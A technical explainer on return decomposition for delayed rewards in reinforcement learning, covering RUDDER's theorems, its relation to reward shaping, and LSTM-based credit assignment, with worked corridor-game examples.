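# Return decomposition for delayed rewards: RUDDER, Align-RUDDER, iterative relative credit refinement and randomized return decomposition

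## Delayed rewards and the credit assignment problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. In many tasks, the score comes late. A chess program gets its score only after the last move, and a program that designs a molecule through a long series of edits can measure the property that matters only when the edits are finished. The program then has to work out which of its decisions led to the score.

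Return decomposition is one way to assign credit. It uses many finished attempts and their total scores to learn how much each step contributed, then gives the program a reward at each step instead of the delayed one. Methods of this kind include RUDDER, Align-RUDDER, iterative relative credit refinement and randomized return decomposition.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the temporal credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

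### The basic terms

In a simple game, a program called the agent moves along a corridor that holds a key and, farther on, a locked door. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, here its position and whether it holds the key. An *action* is a move it can make, such as stepping right or picking up the key. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions and may involve chance, such as walking right and tossing a coin at the key to decide whether to pick it up. After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*, which is 1 for opening the door and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one complete run of the game, say twenty steps, and the *return* is the sum of all its rewards, here 1 if the door opened and 0 if it did not. Textbooks such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also use "return" for the rewards from a given step onward, which is more clearly called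 the *reward-to-go*.

If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the task is a *Markov decision process*. The corridor game is one because position and key determine what can happen next, although strictly the state should also include the number of steps left.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step before it arrives. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. This gives the agent an incentive to reach the reward sooner. Setting γ = 1 removes that incentive, but it can be used when episodes have a known, limited length.

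Three more quantities measure how good a situation or a choice is. The *state value* is the average reward-to-go from a state when the agent follows a given policy. Suppose an agent holding the key reaches the door in time in six out of ten episodes. With γ = 1, the state just after picking up the key has a value of 0.6. The *action value*, or *Q-value*, is the same average for a state and a given first action. At the key, picking it up has a Q-value of 0.6 and walking past it has a Q-value of 0. The policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, so the state value at the key is 0.3. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, so picking up the key has an advantage of +0.3 and walking past it has an advantage of −0.3.

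The advantage is often used as a proxy for credit, though Pignatelli and colleagues stress that the field has no settled definition of credit. They give a case in which the first action alone decides the outcome. Every later action is then optimal, because no other would have done better, but none contributes to the outcome. An agent can know a perfect policy for such a task and still be unable to tell which action mattered. They also distinguish delayed rewards from sparse ones, which the literature often conflates. Rewards are delayed when actions affect the outcome but the feedback arrives late, and sparse when hardly any action affects the outcome.

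### Two ways to estimate a value

An agent does not start out with these values and has to estimate them from experience. *Monte Carlo* estimation waits for the end of the episode, adds up the reward-to-go G that followed a state s, and moves the old estimate V(s) some way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far. *Temporal difference learning*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, does not wait. After a single step it has a reward r and a next state s′, and it fills in the rest of the episode with its own current estimate for s′:

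V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Correcting one estimate with another in this way is *bootstrapping*. Both rules work equally well for Q-values.

The two methods differ in bias and variance. The *bias* of an estimate is the gap between its average and the truth, and its *variance* measures how widely it scatters from one batch of data to the next. Monte Carlo has no bias, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, but it has high variance because G adds up the random events of a whole episode. The temporal difference target has low variance because it contains only one random reward and one random transition, but it is biased because V(s′) is itself an estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade of some bias for less variance. This trade often helps. For example, on a random walk with five states, Sutton's method converged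 faster than Monte Carlo and on less data.

That bargain looks worse when the reward comes late.

### Delay and temporal difference learning

Murphy gives a small example in which information about a delayed reward moves back only one step per episode. An agent passes through three states in sequence and receives a reward of 1 only on leaving the last. All Q-values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update replaces the old estimate completely (α = 1). After the first episode, only the last state has a nonzero Q-value, 1. The middle state's Q-value becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the first state's becomes 0.81 in the third.

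With α = 1 nothing is lost on the way except the discount. But an agent in a random world cannot use α = 1, because each new sample would wipe out everything it had averaged before. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, worked out what follows for smaller learning rates. Assume that all Q-values start at zero and that the only reward comes at the end. Then the state and action i steps before the end receive their first update no earlier than episode i, and the size of that update is

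α^(i+1) × (the final reward of the first episode).

For α = 0.3 and a delay of ten steps, this is less than two millionths of the reward. Eligibility traces, a standard remedy, send each prediction error directly to earlier states, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γλ per step, where λ is a setting below 1. This decay is also exponential, so with γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, about half a percent of the signal is left after fifty steps.

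From this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that temporal difference learning needs a number of updates exponential in the delay to remove its bias. The theorem itself gives only the size of the first update, and later updates add to it. If every episode ran through the same states to the same reward, then without discounting the estimate ten steps back would reach half its true value after roughly 37 episodes at a learning rate of α = 0.3, and that number would grow only in proportion to the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues have in mind a harder case, where chance or exploration sends the agent along a different path each time. They also cite an earlier proof that Q-learning, a temporal difference method for Q-values, is exponentially slow when the learning rate at the ith update is 1/i.

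Their own measurements suggest something between the two. On an artificial task with an adjustable delay, Q-learning needed on average about 66,000 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 172,000 at 20 and 467,000 at 40. Each doubling of the delay multiplied the number of episodes by about 2.6 or 2.7. Exponential growth would have made the second factor much larger than the first, so the slowdown was severe but not exponential over this range.

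### Delay and Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo estimates avoid the slow backward propagation of reward information, but the return of an episode mixes the effect of one decision with everything else that happened afterwards.

The RUDDER paper illustrates this with a watch repairer who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the costs of repair and delivery vary. Delivery costs depend partly on the brand (its packaging, for instance) and partly on factors unrelated to the decision to repair, such as the weather. A Monte Carlo estimate averages over all of these factors, so the repairer can estimate the brand's own costs only after enough sales for the effects of good and bad weather to cancel out.

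The formal version starts from a recursion for the variance of the reward-to-go. With γ = 1,

Var(s, a) = ω(s, a) + E[Var(s′, a′)]

where ω(s, a) is the randomness that enters at this step, from the reward itself and from where the step leads, and the second term is the average variance of all that comes after. Nothing in the recursion shrinks that second term. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that randomness which enters at step k passes back to earlier steps through averages whose weights sum to one, so it spreads without any built-in damping.

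As noise from one state spreads back k steps, the number of states it affects grows exponentially for small k. It multiplies at each step by the average number of states that lead into a given state. If that average is three, one noisy state at the end affects three states one step earlier and about nine the step before that. For large k the number rises only linearly, because the task runs out of new states to affect. The derivation assumes that the connections between states are random. The claim in the paper's introduction that the number of affected states "can grow exponentially" is thus right for short delays or very large state spaces.

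An experiment tested the claim in a grid world with a fixed policy, varying the delay from 5 to 30 steps and comparing ten independent estimators. The number of state-action pairs whose variance exceeded a threshold grew exponentially with the delay, consistent with the early part of the curve. The variance of each Monte Carlo estimate is still inversely proportional to the number of samples, which may be why Monte Carlo did better than Q-learning on the task with the adjustable delay. Monte Carlo needed about 11,000 episodes at a delay of 10 and 57,000 at a delay of 40.

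### The episodic-reward setting

The extreme case of delay is an *episodic reward*, which equals the return and is given to the agent once, at the end of the episode. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) write this reward as a function of the whole episode, and the agent's goal is to maximize its average.

Such a reward usually breaks the Markov property. How well a robot ran cannot be determined from its last posture, so the final reward is no longer a function of the final state and action. Ren and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a learner would have to try every possible episode to recover the reward function, and the number of possible episodes is exponential in their length. They therefore make the common assumption that the episodic reward is approximately a sum of hidden step rewards, each of which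 depends only on the state and action at that step. Distance covered and the number of products a factory makes in an hour both fit this assumption well.

To study delayed rewards without a naturally delayed task, researchers can take a simulator that gives a reward at every step, withhold those rewards, and give their sum at the last step. This changes only the timing of the reward. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, did this with locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to move. Ren and colleagues' assumption that the episodic reward is a sum of step rewards holds exactly in these tasks, because they are built that way. This matters when reading benchmark results, since the assumption may not hold in a real task with a single final score.

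A milder version pays out the accumulated reward every k steps. Gangwani and colleagues used it to test soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns Q-values by temporal differences and uses them to train a policy. On two MuJoCo locomotion tasks, its performance steadily worsened as k increased. They attributed this to poor value estimates, the bias and variance problems described above. The broken Markov property probably also contributes, since a reward that sums up the last k steps is hard to predict from the current state and action alone.

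### Preference labels

Sometimes there is no score at all, only a judgement that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Each clip shows a *segment*, a sequence of observations and actions, and the *preference label* records the choice. A tie counts half for each side, and pairs that the person could not compare are left out. More recent work such as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) keeps the same format. To turn labels into rewards, researchers commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each segment a score S, the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps, and sets

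P(A preferred to B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives the higher score a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the labels. Like a return, the label covers a whole stretch of behaviour and does not single out any step.

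### Two questions for a decomposition

When a method divides a return among the steps of an episode, the shares can answer either of two questions.

One question is which steps earned the reward. This is the natural question if the return is a sum of hidden step rewards, as in the locomotion benchmarks, and a good answer recovers those rewards. In the corridor game, opening the door earned 1 and every other step earned 0.

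The second reckoning gives credit where the outcome became more likely. For tasks that end in success or failure, Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that their ideal step reward is the change in the probability of success. Under the coin-tossing policy, the agent begins with a 0.3 chance of opening the door. Picking up the key raises it to 0.6, and in a successful episode, walking to the door and opening it adds the remaining 0.4. Together with the initial 0.3, these changes add up to the return of 1. The agent therefore receives 0.3 as soon as it picks up the key, whereas under the first reckoning it received nothing for that step.

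## When moving reward to earlier steps leaves the best policy unchanged

If a reward of 0.3 for picking up the key is simply added to the existing rewards, an agent that can also drop the key could collect it repeatedly without ever going near the door. A method that moves reward to earlier steps therefore needs some assurance that the best policy under the new rewards is also best for the original task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues get this assurance by requiring every episode to keep its original total reward, so any reward added early must be subtracted from later rewards.

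### Equal returns mean equal optimal policies

Moving reward can make the reward for a step depend on events before the current state, in which case the task is no longer a Markov decision process. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore use a *sequence-Markov decision process* (SDP). The next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the policy still uses only the current state, but the reward may depend on other parts of the episode.

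Two SDPs are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly return-equivalent* if every possible sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both. Suppose two versions of a game end with a fair coin toss, and the only reward is 1 for heads in the first version and 1 for tails in the second. The versions are return-equivalent because every policy has an expected return of 0.5 in both. They are not strictly return-equivalent, because an episode that ends in heads has a return of 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

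A redistribution that preserves the total reward of each episode produces a strictly return-equivalent SDP. The RUDDER paper proves in Theorem 1 that the optimal policies then stay the same. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is an average over episodes, weighted by their probability. That probability depends on the policy and on how states follow one another, not on the rewards. If every episode keeps its return, every policy therefore keeps its expected return, so the whole ranking of policies is unchanged, including which ones are optimal.

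The theorem's condition is perhaps too easy to meet. Leaving the whole reward at the last step meets it, and so does giving every step an equal share. Neither helps the agent learn which step mattered, so separating useful redistributions from useless ones requires a further criterion.

### Expected future reward

Arjona-Medina and colleagues measure how much delay is left. Number the steps of an episode from 0 to T, and let R_t be the redistributed reward for step t. The *expected future reward* κ is the average of everything still to come after a given state and action, when the agent follows a policy π:

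κ_t = E_π[R_{t+1} + … + R_T | s_t, a_t]

The Q-value in the new process is then the average immediate reward r(s_t, a_t) plus κ_t. In the original task, where only the last step gives a reward, κ equals the entire Q-value at every earlier step. A redistribution is *optimal* if κ is zero at all of those steps. The Q-value then equals the average immediate reward, so there is no expected future reward left to estimate.

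The watch repairer example shows why moving reward to earlier steps helps. Suppose a watch of some brand sells for 100, a repair costs 60 on average, and packing and delivery cost another 25 on average. Repairing is then worth 15 on average. If the repairer waits for each delivery bill before judging a repair, changes in delivery costs due to weather make every judgement noisier. If the repairer instead books the expected 25 at the time of the repair, later bills differ from that amount by an average of zero. The decision to repair then depends only on the average total booked at the time of the repair.

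The paper uses pattern recognition to find the 25. From a record of completed deliveries, a supervised learner can learn that certain weather goes with certain extra costs and attribute those costs to the weather. The remaining cost belongs to the brand and is much less noisy.

### The optimal reward is a difference of Q-values

Theorem 2 identifies the rewards that make κ zero. Write q for the Q-values of the original delayed task under the policy π. A redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is

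E[R_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The first step has no predecessor, so it receives q(s_0, a_0).

One direction of the proof uses a telescoping sum. If the rewards are these differences, then all rewards after step t add up to q(s_T, a_T) − q(s_t, a_t). Given s_t and a_t, the average of q(s_T, a_T) is the average final reward, which is also the definition of q(s_t, a_t). The difference therefore averages to zero, so κ is zero.

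To prove the other direction, we compare an episode's expected total return after step t in the two tasks. In the delayed task, no reward has been given yet, so the expected return is q(s_t, a_t). In the redistributed task, it is the rewards so far plus κ_t. These are equal because redistribution doesn't change any episode's return. If κ is zero, the expected rewards up to step t therefore add up to q(s_t, a_t), and subtracting the same equation for step t−1 gives the formula.

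The reward for a step depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this a second-order Markov reward, and a small example shows why the memory is needed. Suppose road A always leads to a certain crossing, from which the agent succeeds with probability 0.6. Road B leads there half the time and to a dead end otherwise, so its Q-value is 0.3. Arriving at the crossing is no news after road A, and earns nothing. After road B it is good news, and earns 0.3. A reward that depended only on the crossing and the action taken there could not do both. The RUDDER authors conclude that an ordinary Markov decision process cannot in general have an optimal redistribution, which is their reason for introducing SDPs. (The conclusion depends on when the reward is paid, as the comparison with shaping below will show.)

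Theorem 2 also requires the delayed task itself to be a Markov decision process, so the last state must contain enough information to predict the final reward. That fails in the locomotion benchmarks, whose final reward is not Markov. The paper's repair is to add the running total of rewards to the state. The Q-value of the delayed task is then the total so far plus the ordinary Q-value of the original task. Taking differences gives

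(reward just earned) + q_orig(s_t, a_t) − q_orig(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where q_orig is the Q-value with the step rewards restored. This is the prediction error that temporal difference learning would compute if its Q-values were already correct. So even where hidden step rewards exist, an optimal redistribution does not reproduce them. A robot that runs at exactly the speed its policy usually reaches gets no reward after the first step, however fast that is.

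### Averaging immediate rewards

Theorem 3 turns all this into a learning rule. If the redistribution is optimal, the Q-value in the new process is

q_new(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) = q(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_t),

where ψ(s_t) is the average Q-value of the state-action pairs that lead to s_t. The offset ψ does not depend on a_t. Once the current state is known, the choice of action carries no information about how the agent got there, because the policy looks only at the current state. All actions in a state are thus shifted by the same amount, and their differences, and hence their advantages, are the same as in the delayed task.

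The agent can therefore compare two actions in a state by averaging the reward that immediately follows each. At the key in the corridor game, these averages are the two advantages, +0.3 for picking it up and −0.3 for walking past. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare this to a contextual bandit, a problem in which each choice is rewarded immediately and has no later consequences.

The rule also works when a different policy collects the data, provided the redistribution was built for π. The other policy may reach a state by different routes, which changes the offset, but the offset still depends only on the state.

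### Skill and luck

The difference of Q-values can be split into two parts with a clear meaning. The delayed task has no intermediate reward and no discounting, so q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) is simply the expected value of the next state, E[v(s_t) | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}], where v is the state value. Adding and subtracting v(s_t) gives

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = [q(s_t, a_t) − v(s_t)] + [v(s_t) − E[v(s_t) | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}]].

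The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is luck: how much better the state turned out than one could expect after the previous action. In a deterministic task the next state is certain, the luck bracket is zero, and the redistributed reward after the first step is the advantage alone. (The regret account of human preferences scores behaviour by a closely related quantity.)

Suppose that the agent in the corridor always walks towards the door once it has the key, and fails only because it sometimes slips. The last 0.4 of a successful episode's return is then due to luck. In a failed episode with the key, luck contributes −0.6. Once the agent has the key, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4, so the contribution of luck averages to zero.

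Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, reached the same decomposition from another direction. They treat the randomness of the environment as the choices of a second, imaginary agent called nature. After the agent picks an action, nature picks the next state. Nature's choice has an advantage too, which they call B: the value of the state it picked minus the average value of the states it might have picked. For any episode, with rewards at any step,

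G = V(s_0) + Σ γ^t (A_t + γB_t).

The return is the sum of the average return, skill (the advantages) and luck (B). In a deterministic task, B is zero, so only the average return and the advantages remain. With γ = 1 and a single final reward, these are the same terms as in Theorem 2, except for any randomness in the final reward, which Pan and Schölkopf leave out by using expected rewards.

An optimal RUDDER reward combines the advantage of an action with the luck of the transition before it. All actions available in a state share the same luck, so it does not bias the comparison between them, but it adds noise that the agent has to average out. Pan and Schölkopf instead estimate skill and luck as separate functions, by fitting their sum to observed returns. They require the advantages in each state to average to zero under the policy, and the luck terms to average to zero over the possible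 next states. They prove that the true functions solve this problem whatever policy collected the data, and that the solution is unique if that policy tries every possible transition. The luck condition requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually doesn't know, so Pan and Schölkopf train a separate neural network to approximate them.

### The objection that this is reward shaping

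Redistribution looks a lot like an older technique. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer was *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. An agent that picks up the key gains potential and loses it again on dropping the key, so going back and forth earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other added reward of this kind is safe, apart from rescaling the original one.

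Is return decomposition simply shaping under another name? Algebraically, it is. Let g_t be a prediction of the return made from the prefix that ends with step t, and set g_{−1} = 0. RUDDER, which obtains its predictions from a recurrent neural network, pays the change in prediction, g_t − g_{t−1}, at each step. After the last step it pays the correction term G − g_T, where G is the observed return. Now define a potential Φ_t = g_t that is zero before the first step and zero again after the correction, and treat the original reward as a payment of G at that closing moment. With γ = 1,

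- at each step: 0 + Φ_t − Φ_{t−1} = g_t − g_{t−1}
- at the close: G + 0 − Φ_T = G − g_T

These are exactly RUDDER's redistributed rewards. They equal the original rewards plus a shaping term from a potential that depends on the episode's history. The potentials cancel in the sum, which leaves G, so Theorem 1 holds however inaccurate the predictor is.

This is a broader form of shaping than Ng and colleagues studied, because the potential depends on the whole prefix, including the latest action. It is most similar to look-back advice, an extension of shaping whose potential also depends on actions. The same algebra applies to any redistribution whose rewards depend only on the past, since the running total of its rewards can serve as the potential. It does not apply to a variant that Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used in experiments, which spreads the correction evenly over all steps,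 because early rewards then depend on how the episode ended. Theorem 1 still applies to that variant because each episode's total reward is still correct.

Some recent work does not distinguish the two ideas. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both for a single formula, r_t + Φ_t − Φ_{t−1} with γ = 1. The paper trains a language model to agree on plans with a partner who holds private information. Each scenario has two versions that need different plans. After every turn, the training program prompts the model for the plan it would record at that point. The potential is 0.25 if that plan fits the current version. It rises to 0.35 if the deciding fact has also come out and the other version's plan would not fit. If the potential is 0.35 before the last turn and the conversation earns the full final reward of 1, the formula gives 0.65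 for that turn.

This method succeeded on 28.3 percent of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0 percent for the same basic algorithm with all reward given at the end. The difference is eight tasks, which is at best weak evidence that the redistribution helped.

*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* accepts that shaping is a special case of redistribution but argues that it does not solve the same problem. Shaping adds to the original reward without removing it, so the original reward still arrives late and a temporal difference learner still has to propagate it back to the steps that caused it. The paper also argues that a potential that depends only on states cannot identify the relevant actions without the original reward, and that shaping methods keep their potential fixed, whereas RUDDER revises its redistribution as it learns.

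Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values raised by the potential. Shaping by a fixed potential therefore helps little if the potential is uninformative about the late reward, which must still propagate back through as many steps as before.

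If the potential is good enough, no expected future reward is left to propagate back to earlier steps. When the potential is the state value v of the current policy, the reward for a step before the last becomes v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t). Its average for a given state and action is the advantage of that action, and the average of all later rewards is zero. The shaped rewards sum to G − v(s_0), so v(s_0) must be added at the first step to preserve the total. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* contain the matching result for optimal control, which is that the value function of the modified problem is zero when the potential is the optimal value function.

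So a potential that depends only on states can make κ zero and identify the relevant actions. The resulting reward is also Markov, since it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This goes against the RUDDER paper's claim that an optimal redistribution is in general impossible in a Markov decision process. The claim holds if the reward for an action must be fixed before the next state is known, as in the example of the two roads. If the reward can depend on the next state, it can account for luck at the transition where it occurs, and no memory is needed.

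The real disagreement, I would suggest to a reader weighing the two sides, is over where a good potential comes from.

Ng and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, whereas RUDDER learns it from finished episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also report that RUDDER had already found the solution to one artificial task while its network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to use as a value function, though they did not include those results in their paper. A jump in the prediction at a key event can be informative even when the predicted value is wrong. On another task, their paper compares RUDDER with shaping that uses potentials built from the learned redistribution, and RUDDER learned much faster.

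### What the theorems do not guarantee

Return equivalence holds for every policy, but the redistribution is optimal only for the policy whose Q-values were used to construct it. Suppose the corridor agent learns from the redistributed rewards and now always takes the key. Its chance of success from the start is now 0.6, but the old redistribution still gives a reward of 0.3 at the start and 0.3 at the key, so κ at the start is 0.3 instead of zero. The best policy has not changed, but some of the reward is delayed again, and the method has to update its predictions to remove that delay.

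The theorems also don't guarantee fast learning. The RUDDER paper argues that even a non-optimal redistribution ensures correct learning because the optimal policies stay the same, but this is true only for a learner that still takes later rewards into account. If a predictor's output changes only when the door opens or time runs out, taking the key and walking past it both earn an immediate reward of zero. The whole difference between them is in κ, which is +0.3 for taking the key and −0.3 for walking past it. A learner that follows Theorem 3 and averages immediate rewards would therefore not learn to prefer taking the key.

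For this case, Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose that the agent estimate κ by temporal difference learning and add κ_t − κ_{t−1} to each reward, which moves any predictable future reward to the step where it first becomes predictable. These additions also cancel over an episode. However, this brings back temporal difference learning, the slow method that redistribution was meant to replace, at least for any delay the predictor missed.

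The theory also assumes γ = 1 and episodes that end. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward fifty steps earlier makes it worth about 1.65 times as much, so two processes with equal total rewards can rank policies differently. RUDDER uses the undiscounted setting because discounting shrinks the influence of late rewards and so hides the problem of learning from them. The paper says the approach should extend to endless tasks with discounting, but those tasks have no final step where all the rewards can be collected.

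Theorems 1 to 3 describe a redistribution that is already in place, but RUDDER trains its predictor and its policy together, and each changes the data or the rewards that the other learns from. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) proves that this joint training can converge. The proof treats RUDDER as minimizing two errors, the predictor's error on the return and the error of the Q-values on the redistributed rewards. The step sizes for the Q-values shrink faster than those for the predictor, so the predictor can track the policy as it changes more and more slowly. Under these conditions, both the predictor and the Q-values converge with probability one to a local minimum of their errors.

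Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that a local minimum need not be an optimal policy, and they give no rate of convergence. Their proof requires smooth networks and assumes that the error surfaces have isolated minima near the starting point and that training never leaves that neighbourhood. They justify this last assumption only heuristically, by appealing to regularization that keeps the network weights small.

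## RUDDER: crediting changes in an LSTM's return prediction

In Theorem 2, the ideal reward for a step equals a change in the Q-value, but an agent that already knew its Q-values would not need this reward. RUDDER therefore estimates the change with a neural network that predicts the episode's return after every step. Training this network is supervised learning, with an episode as the input and its return as the label.

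### The training loop

The program first collects finished episodes and their returns. A *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network then reads each episode one step at a time and keeps a summary of it in memory cells. In a standard LSTM, learned gates control what enters a cell, what the cell forgets and what it passes on to the rest of the network.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues leave out the forget gate and the output gate. The content of a memory cell at step t is then

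c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t z_t

where z_t is new information from the current step, and the input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the cell. Nothing that happens later can erase or hide what the network has stored. With the usual gates, a later step could wipe out an earlier contribution or suddenly reveal it, and it would be unclear which step deserved the credit.

Training puts most weight on the prediction g_T after the last step. In the version for Atari video games, the network minimizes

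(G − g_T)² + (1/10) (L_every + L_ahead + L_extra)

where G is the observed return. L_every is the average squared error of the predictions at all steps. L_ahead is the error in forecasting the network's own prediction ten steps later, and L_extra covers side tasks such as predicting the reward over the next 10 and 50 frames.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues emphasized the last step because their first approach, using an LSTM as a value function, did not work. Returns vary so much from the start of an episode that the network predicted them poorly there. Near the end, little is still uncertain, so the network can learn which earlier events it needs to remember. The smaller terms then train it to register those events as soon as they happen.

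The reward at each step is then the change in the predicted return. Suppose the trained network in the corridor game predicts 0.25 at the start, 0.65 once the agent has the key, and 0.95 once the door is open. The agent receives 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30 at these three points. The return was 1, so a correction of 0.05 follows the last step. In an episode where the agent takes the key but runs out of time, the prediction might drop from 0.65 to 0.05. The rewards are then 0.25, 0.40 and −0.60, and a correction of −0.05 brings their sum to the actual return of 0.

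The correction term includes both the network's error and any randomness in the final reward. If a coin toss decides that reward, even a perfect network leaves a correction. The two sources are indistinguishable early in training, so a large correction does not by itself mean that the network is bad.

The agent then trains on the new rewards. It can average the immediate reward for each action, as Theorem 3 allows. It can also use the rewards in Q-learning or in a method that adjusts the policy directly. As the policy improves, the agent produces different episodes, the network trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

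### Finding episodes to learn from

The network can learn about a delayed reward only from episodes that reach one. RUDDER has two devices for this.

*Safe exploration* means trying unusual actions while avoiding those that already look bad, since low Q-values may indicate situations where the agent gets stuck. On Atari, eight copies of the agent play in parallel and two of them explore this way. Once per stretch of play, each of the two starts exploring at a random moment and continues for a random length of time. During that time, it picks at random among all actions whose rescaled probability under its policy exceeds a threshold, which is 0.001 for one copy and 0.5 for the other. RUDDER uses these moves to train the LSTM but not the policy.

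The *lessons replay buffer* keeps the most instructive experience, up to 128 stretches of play on Atari. A new stretch replaces the lowest-ranked one if it ranks higher. The ranking gives equal weight to the LSTM's prediction error and the return's distance from the buffer's average. Training also samples stretches with large errors more often. LSTM training starts only when the buffer holds at least 32 stretches and more than one distinct return has occurred.

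The optimal redistribution uses the expected return under the current policy, but the buffer over-represents unusual episodes by design. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred episodes but half of the buffer consists of successes, the network will tend to predict far too high a return at the start of an episode. The optimal policy stays the same, but the predictions no longer quite match those that Theorem 2 requires.

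### Three kinds of contribution analysis

Taking differences of predictions is one form of *contribution analysis*, which attributes a model's prediction to the parts of its input. Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast it with sensitivity analysis, which uses gradients to measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Sensitivity analysis can miss an action that is essential to the outcome if changing the action slightly leaves the prediction unchanged. They consider three methods of contribution analysis.

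RUDDER credits each step with g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the LSTM's prediction of the episode's return after processing step t. If the network predicts as well as possible, this difference equals the change in expected return from the new step.

**Integrated gradients.** This method compares the real input x with a baseline x̃, such as an input of all zeros. It moves gradually from the baseline to the real input and adds up how much each component changes the output F along the way. The contribution of component i is

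(x_i − x̃_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x̃ + u(x − x̃)) du

and the contributions sum to F(x) − F(x̃).

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method starts from the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit hands everything it receives to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a simple LSTM without a forget gate, in which every contribution is positive, step t receives the fraction

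i_t z_t / Σ_τ i_τ z_τ

of the final prediction. A step that wrote three of the ten units in memory gets 30 percent.

The denominator in that fraction is computed over the whole episode, so the credit for picking up a key depends on what the agent did afterwards. Integrated gradients have the same property. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat such rewards as random, which is legitimate but adds variance. They prefer prediction differences because the reward for a step then depends only on the episode up to that step. Errors also tend to cancel. If the network overestimates future reward by 0.2 both before and after a step, the difference between its predictions is still right.

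Another difficulty with relevance propagation is how to divide credit between a gate and the signal it multiplies inside an LSTM. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. On a standard LSTM trained to subtract one number from another, giving all the credit to the signal worked well, while giving the gate a share failed completely.

Arras and colleagues then tried the same rules on a small game in which coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag. The signal-only rule gave the moneybag no credit. The LSTM had stored the moneybag in one cell and used it to open the input gate of another cell that counted coins, so the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. Rules that gave the gate a share of the credit did assign some to the moneybag, and even to the moves that led to it, although a little credit stayed inside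 the network. They did not train an agent on these rewards, but the result matters for delayed rewards because the step that makes later success possible is often the one that needs credit. Using prediction differences avoids having to choose a rule.

### When a late state explains away an early action

A network can predict the return perfectly and still credit the wrong step. Suppose the state in the corridor game includes one bit for holding the key and another for the door being open. The return can then be predicted from the last state alone, so an LSTM trained mainly on its last prediction can ignore all earlier steps, including the one where the agent took the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem. It arises because Theorem 2 requires the last state to be enough to predict the final reward.

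RUDDER addresses this by giving the LSTM the difference Δ between the current state-action pair and the previous one, instead of the state itself. The bit for the key in Δ is 1 only when the agent picks up the key, and 0 at every other step. To use the key in its final prediction, the LSTM has to store that event when it occurs. Once the network also predicts the return at intermediate steps, storing the event can change the prediction at that step, so picking up the key receives credit.

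The formal argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that a later difference gives no information about an earlier one. This is often false. For example, if the door opens only for an agent with a key, the change "door opened" implies that the agent found the key, so the network could leave its prediction unchanged until the door opens. The training terms for early predictions help because they penalize this delay.

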